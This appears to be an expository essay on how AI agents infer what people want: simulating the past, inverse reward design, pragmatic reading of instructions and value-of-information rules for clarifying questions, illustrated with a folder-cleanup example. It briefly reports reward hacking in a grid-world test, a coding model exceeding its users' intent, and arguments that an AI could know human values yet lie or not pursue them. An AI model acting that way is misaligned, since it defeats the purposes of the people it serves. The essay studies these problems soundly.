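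The toy train moves along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with a penalty for any change broke the train immediately, to stop its position from changing. In the apple world the robot had no stated goal, but RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket near some trees that it should pick more. In the battery world the train stops unless someone replaces its battery, and in the hard version the stated reward doesn't mention the train. The other robots' penalties counted using up a battery as damage. RLSP kept the train running because one battery was already gone and the train was still running. This is RLSP's main advantage over a general rule against side effects, which also blocks the side effects people want.

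In the last world, the vase stood on the robot's route but nowhere near Alice's. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so its survival gave RLSP no evidence about her preferences, and the robot walked through it. This happened only when RLSP was given Alice's starting point. When RLSP treated every starting point as equally likely, some of her possible routes went past the vase, so the robot avoided it.

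The result also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. If it underestimates the time, it stays unsure about most of her preferences. If it overestimates, it still learns what to avoid, but it wrongly concludes that she doesn't want apples much, because she has picked only two in what it believes were 100 steps.

The folder is a harder case than the vase, because a vase on a busy route breaks unless people take care, whereas a file stays unless someone deletes it. If nobody has ever tidied the folder, an old draft's survival is little evidence that the user wants it, as with the vase that Alice never passed. If the user has cleared out the folder three times and kept the draft each time, its survival is good evidence that they want it.

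Shah and colleagues acknowledged that parts of the method were unrealistic. The robot had an exact model of how its world worked, and the researchers chose by hand which features its inferred reward could depend on. The robot may also carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set. The inferred reward usually favours leaving things alone and the stated reward usually requires changing something, so the two will often conflict. Adding them together is a crude way to settle this, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

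*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated bodies with moving joints, which have too many possible pasts for a computer to list. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples pasts by running the simulation backwards from the observed state. It trains one neural network to predict which action led to a given state, and another to predict which state came before. It then runs the simulation forwards from the earliest state it reached, using behaviour that suits its current estimate of the reward. If the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward run but not in the backward run, which started from a state where the vase was intact. The algorithm then lowers the reward for broken vases. It also learns the features it uses, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

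Deep RLSP could reproduce some skills from a single snapshot, such as a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg. The snapshot included each joint's speed, which a photograph wouldn't show, and the method still needed a simulator. Lindner and colleagues also point out that if Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, the room doesn't show how clean he would like it to be, a limit that no simulator removes.

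### A language model as the prior

People have written a great deal about what they want and why, and language models have learned from much of it. An agent can use a language model as a prior by having it list possible intents in ordinary language and give each a weight. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) does this with two prompts. The first has the model list the distinct, reasonable possibilities about the user that would lead the agent to act differently. The second has it estimate how likely each is for this user, given the conversation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) similarly has a model score how well each intent fits the conversation. It uses these scores instead of the probabilities the model assigns to the words, because those also shift with typos and text length.

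For the folder, a model might estimate a 50% chance that the user wants to archive everything unused, 30% that they want to delete only the reports that the program can produce again, and 20% that they want to delete everything unused. All three options leave the configuration file alone, so the agent doesn't need to ask about it. They treat the drafts differently, so those are worth asking about. The percentages are only the model's estimates, and if the user wants something that isn't on the list, adjusting the percentages won't reveal it.

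*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of such estimates for individual people. Each digital twin is a language model that is given a real person's earlier answers in its prompt and asked to answer new questions as that person would. People had spent nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions on topics including personality, economic preferences and thinking skills. Peng and colleagues then ran 19 new studies with the same people, covering 164 outcomes, and compared each person's answers with their twin's.

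They divided the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1 to get an accuracy score. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.833. They also measured the correlation between the two answers across people, which is high when people who give higher answers have twins who do too.

| What produced the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
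|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the person's full answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from what the model knows about people in general. Adding hundreds of personal answers raises accuracy by 0.014, and the difference between twins given all the answers and twins given only demographic facts isn't statistically significant. The full answers help more with telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins estimated group averages about as accurately as a sample of ten humans.

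An earlier study had more encouraging results. It built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and the twins matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when asked again. Peng and colleagues reply that the data aren't public and that the survey questions may overlap with the interviews or with the model's training data. The earlier study also calculated its correlations across questions for each person, and a model can do well on that measure by knowing which answers are popular. Peng and colleagues' measure seems more relevant to an agent trying to work out how its user differs from other users.

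*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* lists five distortions: the twins differ too little from each other, lean on stereotypes, represent some groups better than others, have ideological biases, and are more rational than the people they imitate. The last could matter a lot for a user who has forgotten what the configuration file does.

Models often make their worst predictions for people who are far from average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from text they had written, and found that many models' predictions stayed close to a typical person's scores. A model that predicts 3.3 out of 5 for everyone will be off by 0.1 for someone who scores 3.4 and by 1.8 for someone who scores 1.5, but its average error can still look small if most people are near the middle. The most convincing evidence that a model could predict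 individuals' scores came from GPT-4, but only for certain traits. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may do better.

### What memory adds

Many assistants now store what users have told them, which could make up for a generic prior. The evidence so far suggests that more memory isn't always better. *PACIFIC* (2026) increased the number of stored preferences in a model's prompt from 5 to 25, and accuracy fell from 61.75% to 59.5%. The drop is small, but accuracy would have risen if the extra preferences had helped.

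In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions, and some of the answers drew on their stored memories. They didn't consistently prefer the answers that used memory, and they were less favourable when the personalisation was heavier. Automatic judges rated those answers more highly than the users did, so an assistant trained on such judges would probably bring up the past more often than people want. A reward model trained on the users' judgements did better. When people clearly preferred one of two answers, it picked that one 72.8% of the time, including for people it had no data on.

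Part of the difficulty seems to be knowing when a memory applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) introduces RPEval, a test of whether an assistant can decide when and how to use a remembered preference. If the folder's owner once asked the agent to delete some screenshots without checking first, the agent should remember that the next time there are screenshots, but it should not treat the request as permission to delete three years of drafts.

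### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Language models know a lot about what people want, but alignment researchers disagree about how much this helps. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that researchers at MIRI, including Yudkowsky and Soares, should now think alignment somewhat easier than they once did. His claim was about specifying values, which means having a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. This takes more than an AI that understands values, because such an AI might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually does what people intend even when their words are ambiguous. Barnett concluded that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He did not claim that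 the MIRI researchers had expected AI to lack any understanding of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about those values.

Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In the talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett also quoted Soares as saying that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

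Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had always been concerned with getting something into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. He said he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people approve of. Soares pointed out that *The Value Learning Problem* had already drawn this distinction. He added that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough to identify a goal that a very powerful system could safely optimise. Another commenter noted that an AI could also find out what is good by calling a random phone number and asking, and nobody thinks this solves alignment.

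Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and said this changed some of their thinking about AI. A year later, Barnett restated his argument without the claims about MIRI. He wrote that around 2015 many people expected an AI to follow a slightly flawed goal to a disastrous extreme, but that language models usually don't treat instructions that way.

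The quotations seem to support both sides in part. Soares's paper shows that MIRI had long distinguished between an AI knowing what people want and pursuing it, as its researchers say. The *Fantasia* talk suggests that they also saw writing down the right objective as a serious difficulty, as Barnett says. GPT-4's behaviour is good evidence that a usable first guess about ordinary human judgements is now easy to get. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a powerful system searched for whatever outcome the model rated highest, because such a search would tend to find the model's mistakes.

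MIRI's argument shows that an AI system can know what people want without pursuing it, but it can't show how often this happens in current systems. The coding model that went beyond its users' intent more often than its predecessor is a small piece of evidence that it sometimes happens, since the model could probably have told those users, if asked, that they would object.

Barnett's average person is a good enough first guess when the system can ask the supervisor about whatever is particular to them. This makes it easier for the system to know what the supervisor wants, but it helps less with the difficulty MIRI emphasises, because a system that isn't trying to do what its supervisor wants could ask a sensible question and ignore the answer.

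## Reading an instruction as evidence of what was left unsaid

Background data show what people in general want, but an instruction comes from one supervisor with one task in mind. A system can learn from what the instruction leaves out as well as what it includes. If the folder's owner doesn't mention the configuration file, they may not mind losing it, or they may never have thought of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot could allow for both possibilities when the instruction is a reward function.

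### A reward function as a clue

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any. Her reward function is a proxy reward, which may differ from what she wants. A robot that simply maximises it will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest route.

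Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that Alice probably chose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, the world she designed it for. It assumes nothing about how well the proxy works elsewhere. As a formula:

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × V) / Z

V is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. To find it, the robot works out what it would do there if it maximised the proxy, then scores the result with the candidate true reward. β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. This is the noisy human model again, with reward functions in place of actions. Z, the normalising constant, adds up exp(β × V) over every proxy Alice could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

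P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z

Suppose the training environment has a dirt route and a grass route, and Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. The robot starts out thinking that she is equally likely to prefer either route, that her preference is worth 2 points, and that there is a 10% probability she minds lava. Half the proxies she could have written lead to each route. At β = 1, an Alice who prefers dirt has an 88% chance of writing a proxy that leads to dirt, and an Alice who prefers grass has a 12% chance. The robot therefore becomes 88% confident that she prefers dirt. But there is no lava in training, so an Alice who minds lava is as likely to write this proxy as one who doesn't, and the probability that she minds it stays at 10%.

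This holds only if grass and lava are unrelated in the robot's prior. If people who keep robots off the grass also tend to be careful about other terrain, the proxy is weak evidence that Alice wants the robot to avoid lava too.

### What to do about the lava

Suppose a lava cell is worth 0 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and crossing one saves 3 points compared with going round. The robot can also ask Alice first, which takes 1 point off its score.

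| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Cross the lava | 3 − 0.1 × 50 = −2 |
| Go round | 0 |
| Ask, then cross only if Alice doesn't mind | 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally will cross, because it counts only the 3 points. A careful robot goes round. A robot that can ask does better than either, because it can take the shortcut nine times out of ten without risking the loss of 50 points.

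The robots in the 2017 experiments couldn't ask, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a risk-averse planner, which draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. They decided against maximising expected reward because that ignores how unsure the robot is. It is the same as planning with the average reward function, which here gives lava a value of −5.

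Both planners go round in this example. If the probability of −50 were only 2%, crossing would have an expected value of 3 − 1 = 2, and a planner that maximises expected reward would cross. The risk-averse planner would still go round, as long as its sample included a reward function that penalises lava. On those numbers, it gives up 2 points of expected reward. The best argument for its caution is probably that nobody should trust the 2%, because it comes entirely from the prior and training didn't test it.

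One technical difficulty in planning for the worst case is that rewards have no natural zero. If the robot describes its options so that one scores 0 under every reward function, the planner will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. The planner therefore has to measure each option against some baseline. The robot's average experience in training worked best as the baseline. With it, an unsure robot falls back on something like its training behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected that this worked because the test maps looked much like the training maps.

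They also got better results by taking the worst case separately at each step rather than once for the whole route. If a route crosses both lava and ice, a whole-route planner counts both dangers only if a single sampled reward function penalises both, while a step-by-step planner also counts both when one function penalises lava and another penalises ice.

### Lavaland

The normalising constant, Z, makes the calculation hard. Each term in Z requires the robot to work out how it would behave under another proxy, which is itself a planning problem, and each candidate true reward has its own Z. The robot still needs Z, because without it, adding 100 points to every route would make a candidate look far more probable, even though the candidate would explain Alice's choice no better.

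Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums the terms for a random sample of proxies. The other sums over routes instead of proxies, and in effect the robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more reliable the robot assumes she is as a designer, the larger β is.

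They tested both in Lavaland, a grid world in which the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and the test maps also had 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered the lava. In the easiest version, the robot could recognise lava but the proxy gave lava an arbitrary value. The IRD robot avoided the lava. Another version tested reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test some cells registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The IRD robot went to those cells less often than the literal robot did.

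In the hardest versions, nothing identified lava directly, and the robot had only 50 noisy readings for each cell. IRD did about as well as in the easy versions when the researchers fitted the proxy directly to these readings. Every method did much worse when they instead used a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. This classifier had to give lava one of those labels, and sometimes labeled it as the target.

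NIPS reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) liked the idea more than the experiments. One described the test worlds as simple toys and asked for a real task with a reward function written by a person. Another asked where the prior should come from. Both requests seem fair. No human designer took part, and in the easy versions the researchers picked the proxy at random. The results show that a robot can avoid unfamiliar terrain by treating its reward function as uncertain, but not that people write reward functions the way the paper's formula assumes.

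Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a risk-averse robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expected that using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions would be key.

### Getting more from the designer

Two papers from the following year obtained more evidence from the same designer. One of them, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, so that no single proxy has to work everywhere. It applies the IRD formula to each proxy and combines the results, assuming that the designer's choice in one environment depends only on the true reward and that environment. Alice can then think about one map at a time, and she will probably notice if one contains lava.

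*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the system choose questions to ask the designer of its reward function. In the paper's example, Alice is designing a flight-booking agent. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the agent picks the right flight from the training set, a $7 nonstop. The agent never picks an overnight flight in training, so she forgets to penalise them, and later it books one because it is cheaper.

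IRD alone can't fix this. It learns from Alice's proxy only that the nonstop flight was best, and even a person couldn't work out her view of overnight flights from that. So the system asks her to choose between two reward functions, neither of which leads to the best flight. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the system learns that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight, which her finished design couldn't have shown.

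With five possible reward functions, there are five possible answers to which one Alice thinks is best, but 120 ways she could rank them all. In tests with simulated designers, asking as few as five small, randomly chosen questions led to better behaviour in new environments than full IRD. Choosing the questions for how much they would reveal improved behaviour further. Mindermann and colleagues worried that real people would find it hard to compare two complete reward functions, so they also designed questions in which Alice sets the weights of a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the system fixes the rest.

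### Things too obvious to mention

Alice left out lava because she didn't expect it. People also leave out things they assume will happen anyway. Someone who asks an agent to delete old reports may assume the files will go to the recycle bin, as they do when people delete files themselves, and so see no reason to say that the files should be recoverable. But an agent that deletes from the command line can bypass the bin.

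In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues infer what an instruction leaves unsaid from bottleneck states, which every path to the goal has to pass through. In their example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which they would like to see. Both are bottlenecks on the tourist's mental map, so they ask only for the museum, but the robot's map includes the metro, which avoids both.

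The robot doesn't know exactly what the tourist believes, so it starts with a set of models the tourist might hold. In each model, it tests every state by adding a penalty, larger than the reward for reaching the goal, for visiting that state. If the best plan still earns a positive reward, some path to the goal avoids the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. The robot then combines the bottlenecks from all the models into a list of possible unstated subgoals.

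The robot then looks for the largest sets of these subgoals that it can achieve together. If it can achieve all of them, it does so without asking. Suppose it can take the tourist through the centre, but roadworks have closed the bridge. It can include the centre and only has to ask whether the bridge matters. If the tourist says no, the robot has a suitable plan. If the tourist says yes, no plan will satisfy them, and the robot can tell them so.

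Tulli and colleagues prove that it is optimal to ask first about subgoals the robot can't achieve at all. If the robot asks about something else first, it may still have to ask about those subgoals, depending on the answer. For subgoals that are possible individually but not together, the robot calculates the sequence of questions it expects to be shortest.

Compared with asking about every bottleneck, this reduced the average number of questions from 11.6 to 3.2 on maze maps of 64 cells. On maps of the same size divided into four rooms, the average was 3.2 with either method, so the saving depends on the layout. The agent also needed about five minutes of preparation to work out which questions it could skip, which is a long time for such small maps.

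In a study with 54 people, 68.5% said they would rather buy a robot that asked one well-chosen question than a robot that asked about everything. The preference was statistically significant for a tour guide, where the alternative robot asked 22 questions, but not for an office assistant, where it asked five. Tulli and colleagues assume that people answer correctly, but the study gives some reason to doubt this. Participants picked the response that matched the best way of doing the task only 68.1% of the time, and nearly everyone got a question about loading coffee beans wrong. The researchers take these mistakes as evidence that people picture the task differently from the robot. That seems right, but people who picture the task wrongly may also give misleading answers.

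### Instructions that rest on a wrong picture of the robot

A supervisor can also be wrong about what the robot can do, just as the tourist was wrong about the city. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine a user who asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up to the cupboard, take down the good tea leaves and brew them. The robot can't climb ladders, but it could reach some poor-quality leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. Making tea with those would satisfy the request but disappoint the user.

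The plan is useful even though the robot can't carry it out. The robot simulates it using the user's beliefs about the robot and looks at the state the user expects at the end, in which there is tea, the leaves are good and the robot has used the ladder. The user's real goal must include what they asked for and can't include anything outside that final state:

stated goal ⊆ real goal ⊆ the state the user expects the plan to produce

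Here ⊆ means "is contained in". If the robot can bring about the whole expected state in its own way, it has met the goal, whatever the goal was. Otherwise it asks about particular facts, such as whether the user would mind if the tea wasn't made with water. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking "are you sure you only need tea?" would fail, because people don't think to mention what they take for granted.

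To decide which facts to ask about, the robot looks for unnecessary effort:

P(fact is part of the goal) ∝ exp(−β × the gap between the cost of the user's plan and the cost of the cheapest plan that also achieves the fact)

Suppose the user's plan takes eight steps, but the user believes that making any tea would take only four. If the shortest way to get good leaves also takes eight, the gap is 0 and the fact gets a weight of 1. Every plan for tea includes boiled water, so its gap is 4 and, at β = 1, its weight is about 0.02. The user's extra work suggests that the good leaves matter. Using the ladder gets a high weight for the same reason, so the robot has to ask about it. Once the user says that the ladder doesn't matter, the robot can fetch the good leaves some other way. In ten runs of this example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions.

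The method needed no questions in 13 of 25 standard planning problems. In the other 12, it asked between about a quarter and nearly all of the possible questions. The researchers created the simulated users' beliefs by randomly deleting parts of the correct model, and gave the robot full access to those beliefs. With a real user, the robot would have to guess them, and a wrong guess could make it leave out the fact that mattered.

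In a second paper, *Expectation Alignment* (2024), Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that such mistakes undermine IRD itself. For example, a supervisor might want a robot to press one of two switches, but be mistaken about which leads to a safe state and which to an unsafe one. Any reward function that would work if the supervisor were right makes the robot press the wrong switch, and the supervisor will think any function that works in reality is wrong. They conclude that there may be no single true reward function for IRD to find.

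The proof is valid, but it relies on a detail of the example. The robot can't act after it reaches either state, and rewards depend on actions, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward function would be right in both pictures. This is a good reason to say what result you want as well as how to get it. For example, a user who types an exact delete command, which is like rewarding a switch press, can also describe the safe state by adding "free up 10 gigabytes without losing anything I can't replace."

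Their alternative is to recover which states the supervisor expects the robot to reach or avoid. If a plan is optimal in the supervisor's picture, the supervisor can't want the robot to avoid any state the plan visits, or require it to reach any state the plan skips. The robot tries to satisfy all the remaining possible expectations and asks only about the ones that get in the way. In five kinds of grid world, it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, and its final plans never violated an expectation. A version of IRD that skipped the Bayesian calculation and couldn't ask questions violated between 0.9 and 6, so the comparison mainly shows that asking helps.

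### What the wording implies

Most people give instructions in words, and the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners interpret a sentence in light of what the speaker could have said instead. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance was, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The listener may well conclude that the performance was dull, because Betsy would probably have praised a good one.

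The Rational Speech Act framework turns this into a calculation, which *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes as Bayesian inference over what the speaker meant:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

Suppose the folder's owner writes that some of the reports are out of date. This is literally true even if all of them are, so a literal listener who starts with even odds between "all" and "only some" stays at 50%. But a speaker who meant "all" could have said so unambiguously. If speakers choose words in proportion to how well a literal listener would understand them, one who means "all" says "some" a third of the time, while one who means "only some" always does. An agent that starts with the same even odds should therefore be 75% confident that some of the reports are still current. The pragmatic robot in the block game reasoned about moves in much the same way, and IRD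 applies similar reasoning to reward functions.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to how far ahead a speaker is thinking. In the paper's simulations, speakers thinking about one known situation tended to give instructions, such as "archive these three drafts", while speakers thinking about unknown future situations tended to describe what they valued, such as "I don't like losing drafts". The listener in the paper infers both what the speaker wants and how far ahead they were thinking, so it can avoid treating an instruction about three drafts as a rule for every draft.

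Language models can supply the probabilities in these formulas. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) tests this on statements about prices. For example, a friend who says that a kettle cost a thousand dollars probably means that it was expensive. In the method, a model estimates how likely each price is and how likely a speaker with a given aim would be to say each thing, and the formula combines these estimates. The results matched human interpretations notably better than the same models' one-step answers did. The match was closer still when the models supplied only the prior probabilities, which suggests that they estimate what is likely in the world better than how people choose their words.

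Inferring unstated requirements can also produce errors. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) reports that a tool for extracting software requirements from conversations found every explicit requirement, but that about a quarter of what it listed was wrong. When people ended a sentence with "right?", the tool sometimes misread it as a request to automate a task that was already automatic. The researchers recommend treating the unstated requirements it suggests as topics for the next conversation.

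Agents also miss much of what users leave out. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks with unstated requirements. For example, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space implicitly wants to keep active projects and files without backups. The agent could discover the requirements by looking around before acting. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all of them in 48.3% of the tasks. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so agents probably fail much less often on ordinary requests.

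### When the supervisor made a mistake

All of these methods assume that the supervisor was competent in the cases they considered. This is fairly plausible for engineers, who, as Mindermann and colleagues describe, watch how the system behaves in training and adjust the reward function until the behaviour looks right. It is less plausible for a user who types one sentence and doesn't watch what the system does with it.

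Suppose Alice prefers dirt but mistakenly writes a proxy that sends the robot over the grass even in training. The robot becomes 88% confident that she prefers grass at β = 1, and 99.995% confident at β = 5. It might then ask her about lava, which she never considered, but it would see no reason to ask about her mistake over grass. Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude bugs in the reward code from their analysis, but cite earlier research that found people often specify rewards badly even without such bugs.

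The same assumption affects goal alignment. If the user forgets to mention the good leaves in the instructions for making tea, those leaves aren't part of the state the user expects. The robot then treats them as outside the goal and never asks about them.

The system also has to know which cases the supervisor considered. If there had been lava on the shortest training route and Alice had still left it out, the formula would make the robot almost certain that lava is harmless, because she would have seen the robot drive into it and said so if she minded. The simulated listeners in research on pragmatic speakers have a similar weakness. According to *Must AI Spell It Out?*, they never account for the possibility that the speaker overlooked something.

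One remedy is to give that possibility a probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice thought about lava, and that she would have penalised it if she had thought about it and minded. Her silence then lowers the probability that she minds from 10% to about 5%. Crossing is now worth about 0.4 and asking about 1.8, so the robot should still ask. If there is a 90% chance that she thought about lava, the probability that she minds falls to about 1%, and crossing without asking becomes slightly better. For the folder, it could matter whether the user wrote the request with the file list open or from memory on a phone.

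## Deciding whether to ask and what to ask

The robot facing the lava did best by asking Alice first, because the chance of a safe shortcut was worth more than the point it lost by asking. In general, an agent should ask a question if it expects to do better after hearing the answer than by acting now, and by enough to justify the trouble of asking.

### Putting a value on an answer

The agent needs a probability for each possible intent and a score for each action under each intent. From these it works out the expected score of every action, and the highest of them is the value of acting now. To value a question, the agent goes through the answers the supervisor might give. For each answer, it updates its probabilities as if it had heard that answer, picks the best action again and notes the expected score. It then averages these scores, weighting each by the probability of the answer. The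 improvement is the value of information:

value of information = expected score of the best action after the answer − expected score of the best action now

The agent asks a question when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models and traces it to decision theorists of the 1960s.

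Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that the value of information is never negative before the agent subtracts the penalty for asking. Whatever the user answers, the agent can still do what it had planned, so being able to change its plan can't hurt on average. The proof assumes that the agent correctly predicts how likely each answer is, and that asking changes only what the agent knows. If the agent would do the same thing after every possible answer, the question has no value.

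### Two folders with the same uncertainty

Suppose the agent has read the request to clear out the project folder and thinks there is an 80% chance that the user wants the old files archived and a 20% chance that the user wants them deleted.

| | User wants an archive (80%) | User wants deletion (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the files | 10 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Delete the files | −40 | 10 | −30 |

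Archiving is right for most users and tolerable for the rest, who can empty the archive later. A perfect answer would raise the agent's expected score from 9.2 to 10, a gain of 0.8. If the time and attention a question takes from the user count as a loss of 1 point, the agent should archive the files without asking.

Now suppose the agent has nowhere to put an archive, so it must either delete the files or leave them. It estimates an 80% chance that the user wants them deleted and a 20% chance that the user wants to keep them.

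| | User wants deletion (80%) | User wants to keep the files (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 10 | −40 | 0 |
| Leave the files | 0 | 10 | 2 |

Here acting now is worth only 2, even though the agent is just as confident as before. A perfect answer is again worth 10, so the agent gains 8 by asking.

Users sometimes misread a question or answer too quickly, so suppose the answer is right only 90% of the time. The user says "delete" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the agent then deletes the files. This adds 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 40 = 6.4 to the expected score. If the user says "keep", the agent leaves the files, which adds 0.18 × 10 = 1.8. The total is 8.2, which is 6.2 more than the expected score without asking. Even with an unreliable answer, this gain is far larger than the points lost by asking.

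Many systems instead choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty from an answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, the sum of −P × log₂ P over the possible intents. It is 1 bit for even odds and 0.72 bits for an 80/20 split. A perfect answer therefore provides 0.72 bits about either folder, though it is worth ten times as much for the second. Information gain can also rank questions in the wrong order. The unreliable answer about the second folder provides 0.36 bits and is worth 6.2, while a perfect answer about the first provides 0.72 bits and is worth 0.8.

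Asking until the agent is confident enough has the same problem. If answers are always correct and each question carries a penalty of 1, the agent should archive the first folder without asking once it is 75% confident that the user wants that, but it should delete the second without asking only once it is 98% confident. Using one threshold for both will lead to too many questions about the first folder or too many files lost from the second.

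Information gain does suit some tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that it is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true intent. This score is sensible for an agent that only has to report what people probably want, as in a survey, but the folder agent also has to act on what the person wants.

Language models often ask about things that wouldn't change what they do. In planning tasks designed for *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), models were only slightly more likely to uncover facts that changed the best plan than similar facts that didn't.

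Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule in a mixed game of 20 questions, where naming the right animal earned 1 point and the right disease earned 10, and in tasks about choosing flights and shopping online. They compared it with a model that asked until its confidence passed a threshold, which they tuned separately for each task and each penalty for asking. Without any tuning, the rule matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. They call the method parameter-free, but someone still has to decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth compared with a correctly named animal, and how large the penalty for asking should be.

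The rule also depends on the agent's probabilities, so overconfident agents, which most need to ask, place the lowest value on asking. Suppose the agent wrongly thinks there is only a 1% chance that the user wants to keep the files in the second folder. It then values a perfect answer at 0.5, less than the penalty for asking, and deletes the files. If the real chance is 20%, it scores 0 on average when it could have scored 9 by asking. The same happens when the user's intent is missing from the agent's list.

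### How REVOIR decides

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published REVOIR, an assistant with the rule built in. REVOIR treats a conversation as an assistance game and gets the numbers from a language model.

REVOIR lists intents that would explain the request (five in the question-answering tests). It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, then divides each score by the total and treats the results as probabilities. It then drafts an action, and the model scores the draft against each intent. The value of acting is the average of these draft scores, weighted by the probabilities.

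Next, REVOIR drafts several questions. For each question, it predicts how a user with each intent would reply, revises its probabilities based on that reply, drafts a new action and scores it. It averages these scores and subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and writing the answer. If the best question scores higher than acting immediately, REVOIR asks it, waits for the real answer and starts again; otherwise it acts.

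Earlier work usually assumed that the conversation ends once the agent acts, but users often reply to correct it. REVOIR can therefore add the value of a possible correction to the value of acting. The chance of a later correction can make asking unnecessary. Suppose that in the second folder the agent leaves the files and tells the user so. A user who wanted to keep them is satisfied, and a user who wanted them deleted writes back. If writing back reduces the value by 1, leaving the files is now worth 0.8 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2, while asking first is worth 9. Leaving the files is slightly better because only users who wanted them deleted have to write. If a correction reduces the value by more than 1.25, perhaps because users are annoyed to find the job not done, asking is better again. The possibility of a correction doesn't make deleting the files more valuable, because the user can't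 undo the deletion.

REVOIR approximates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent, whatever the action. This is reasonable in question answering, where the assistant can replace a wrong answer with a better one. For the folder, the designer would have to make sure the score after a correction reflects that deleted files are gone.

### REVOIR in two tests

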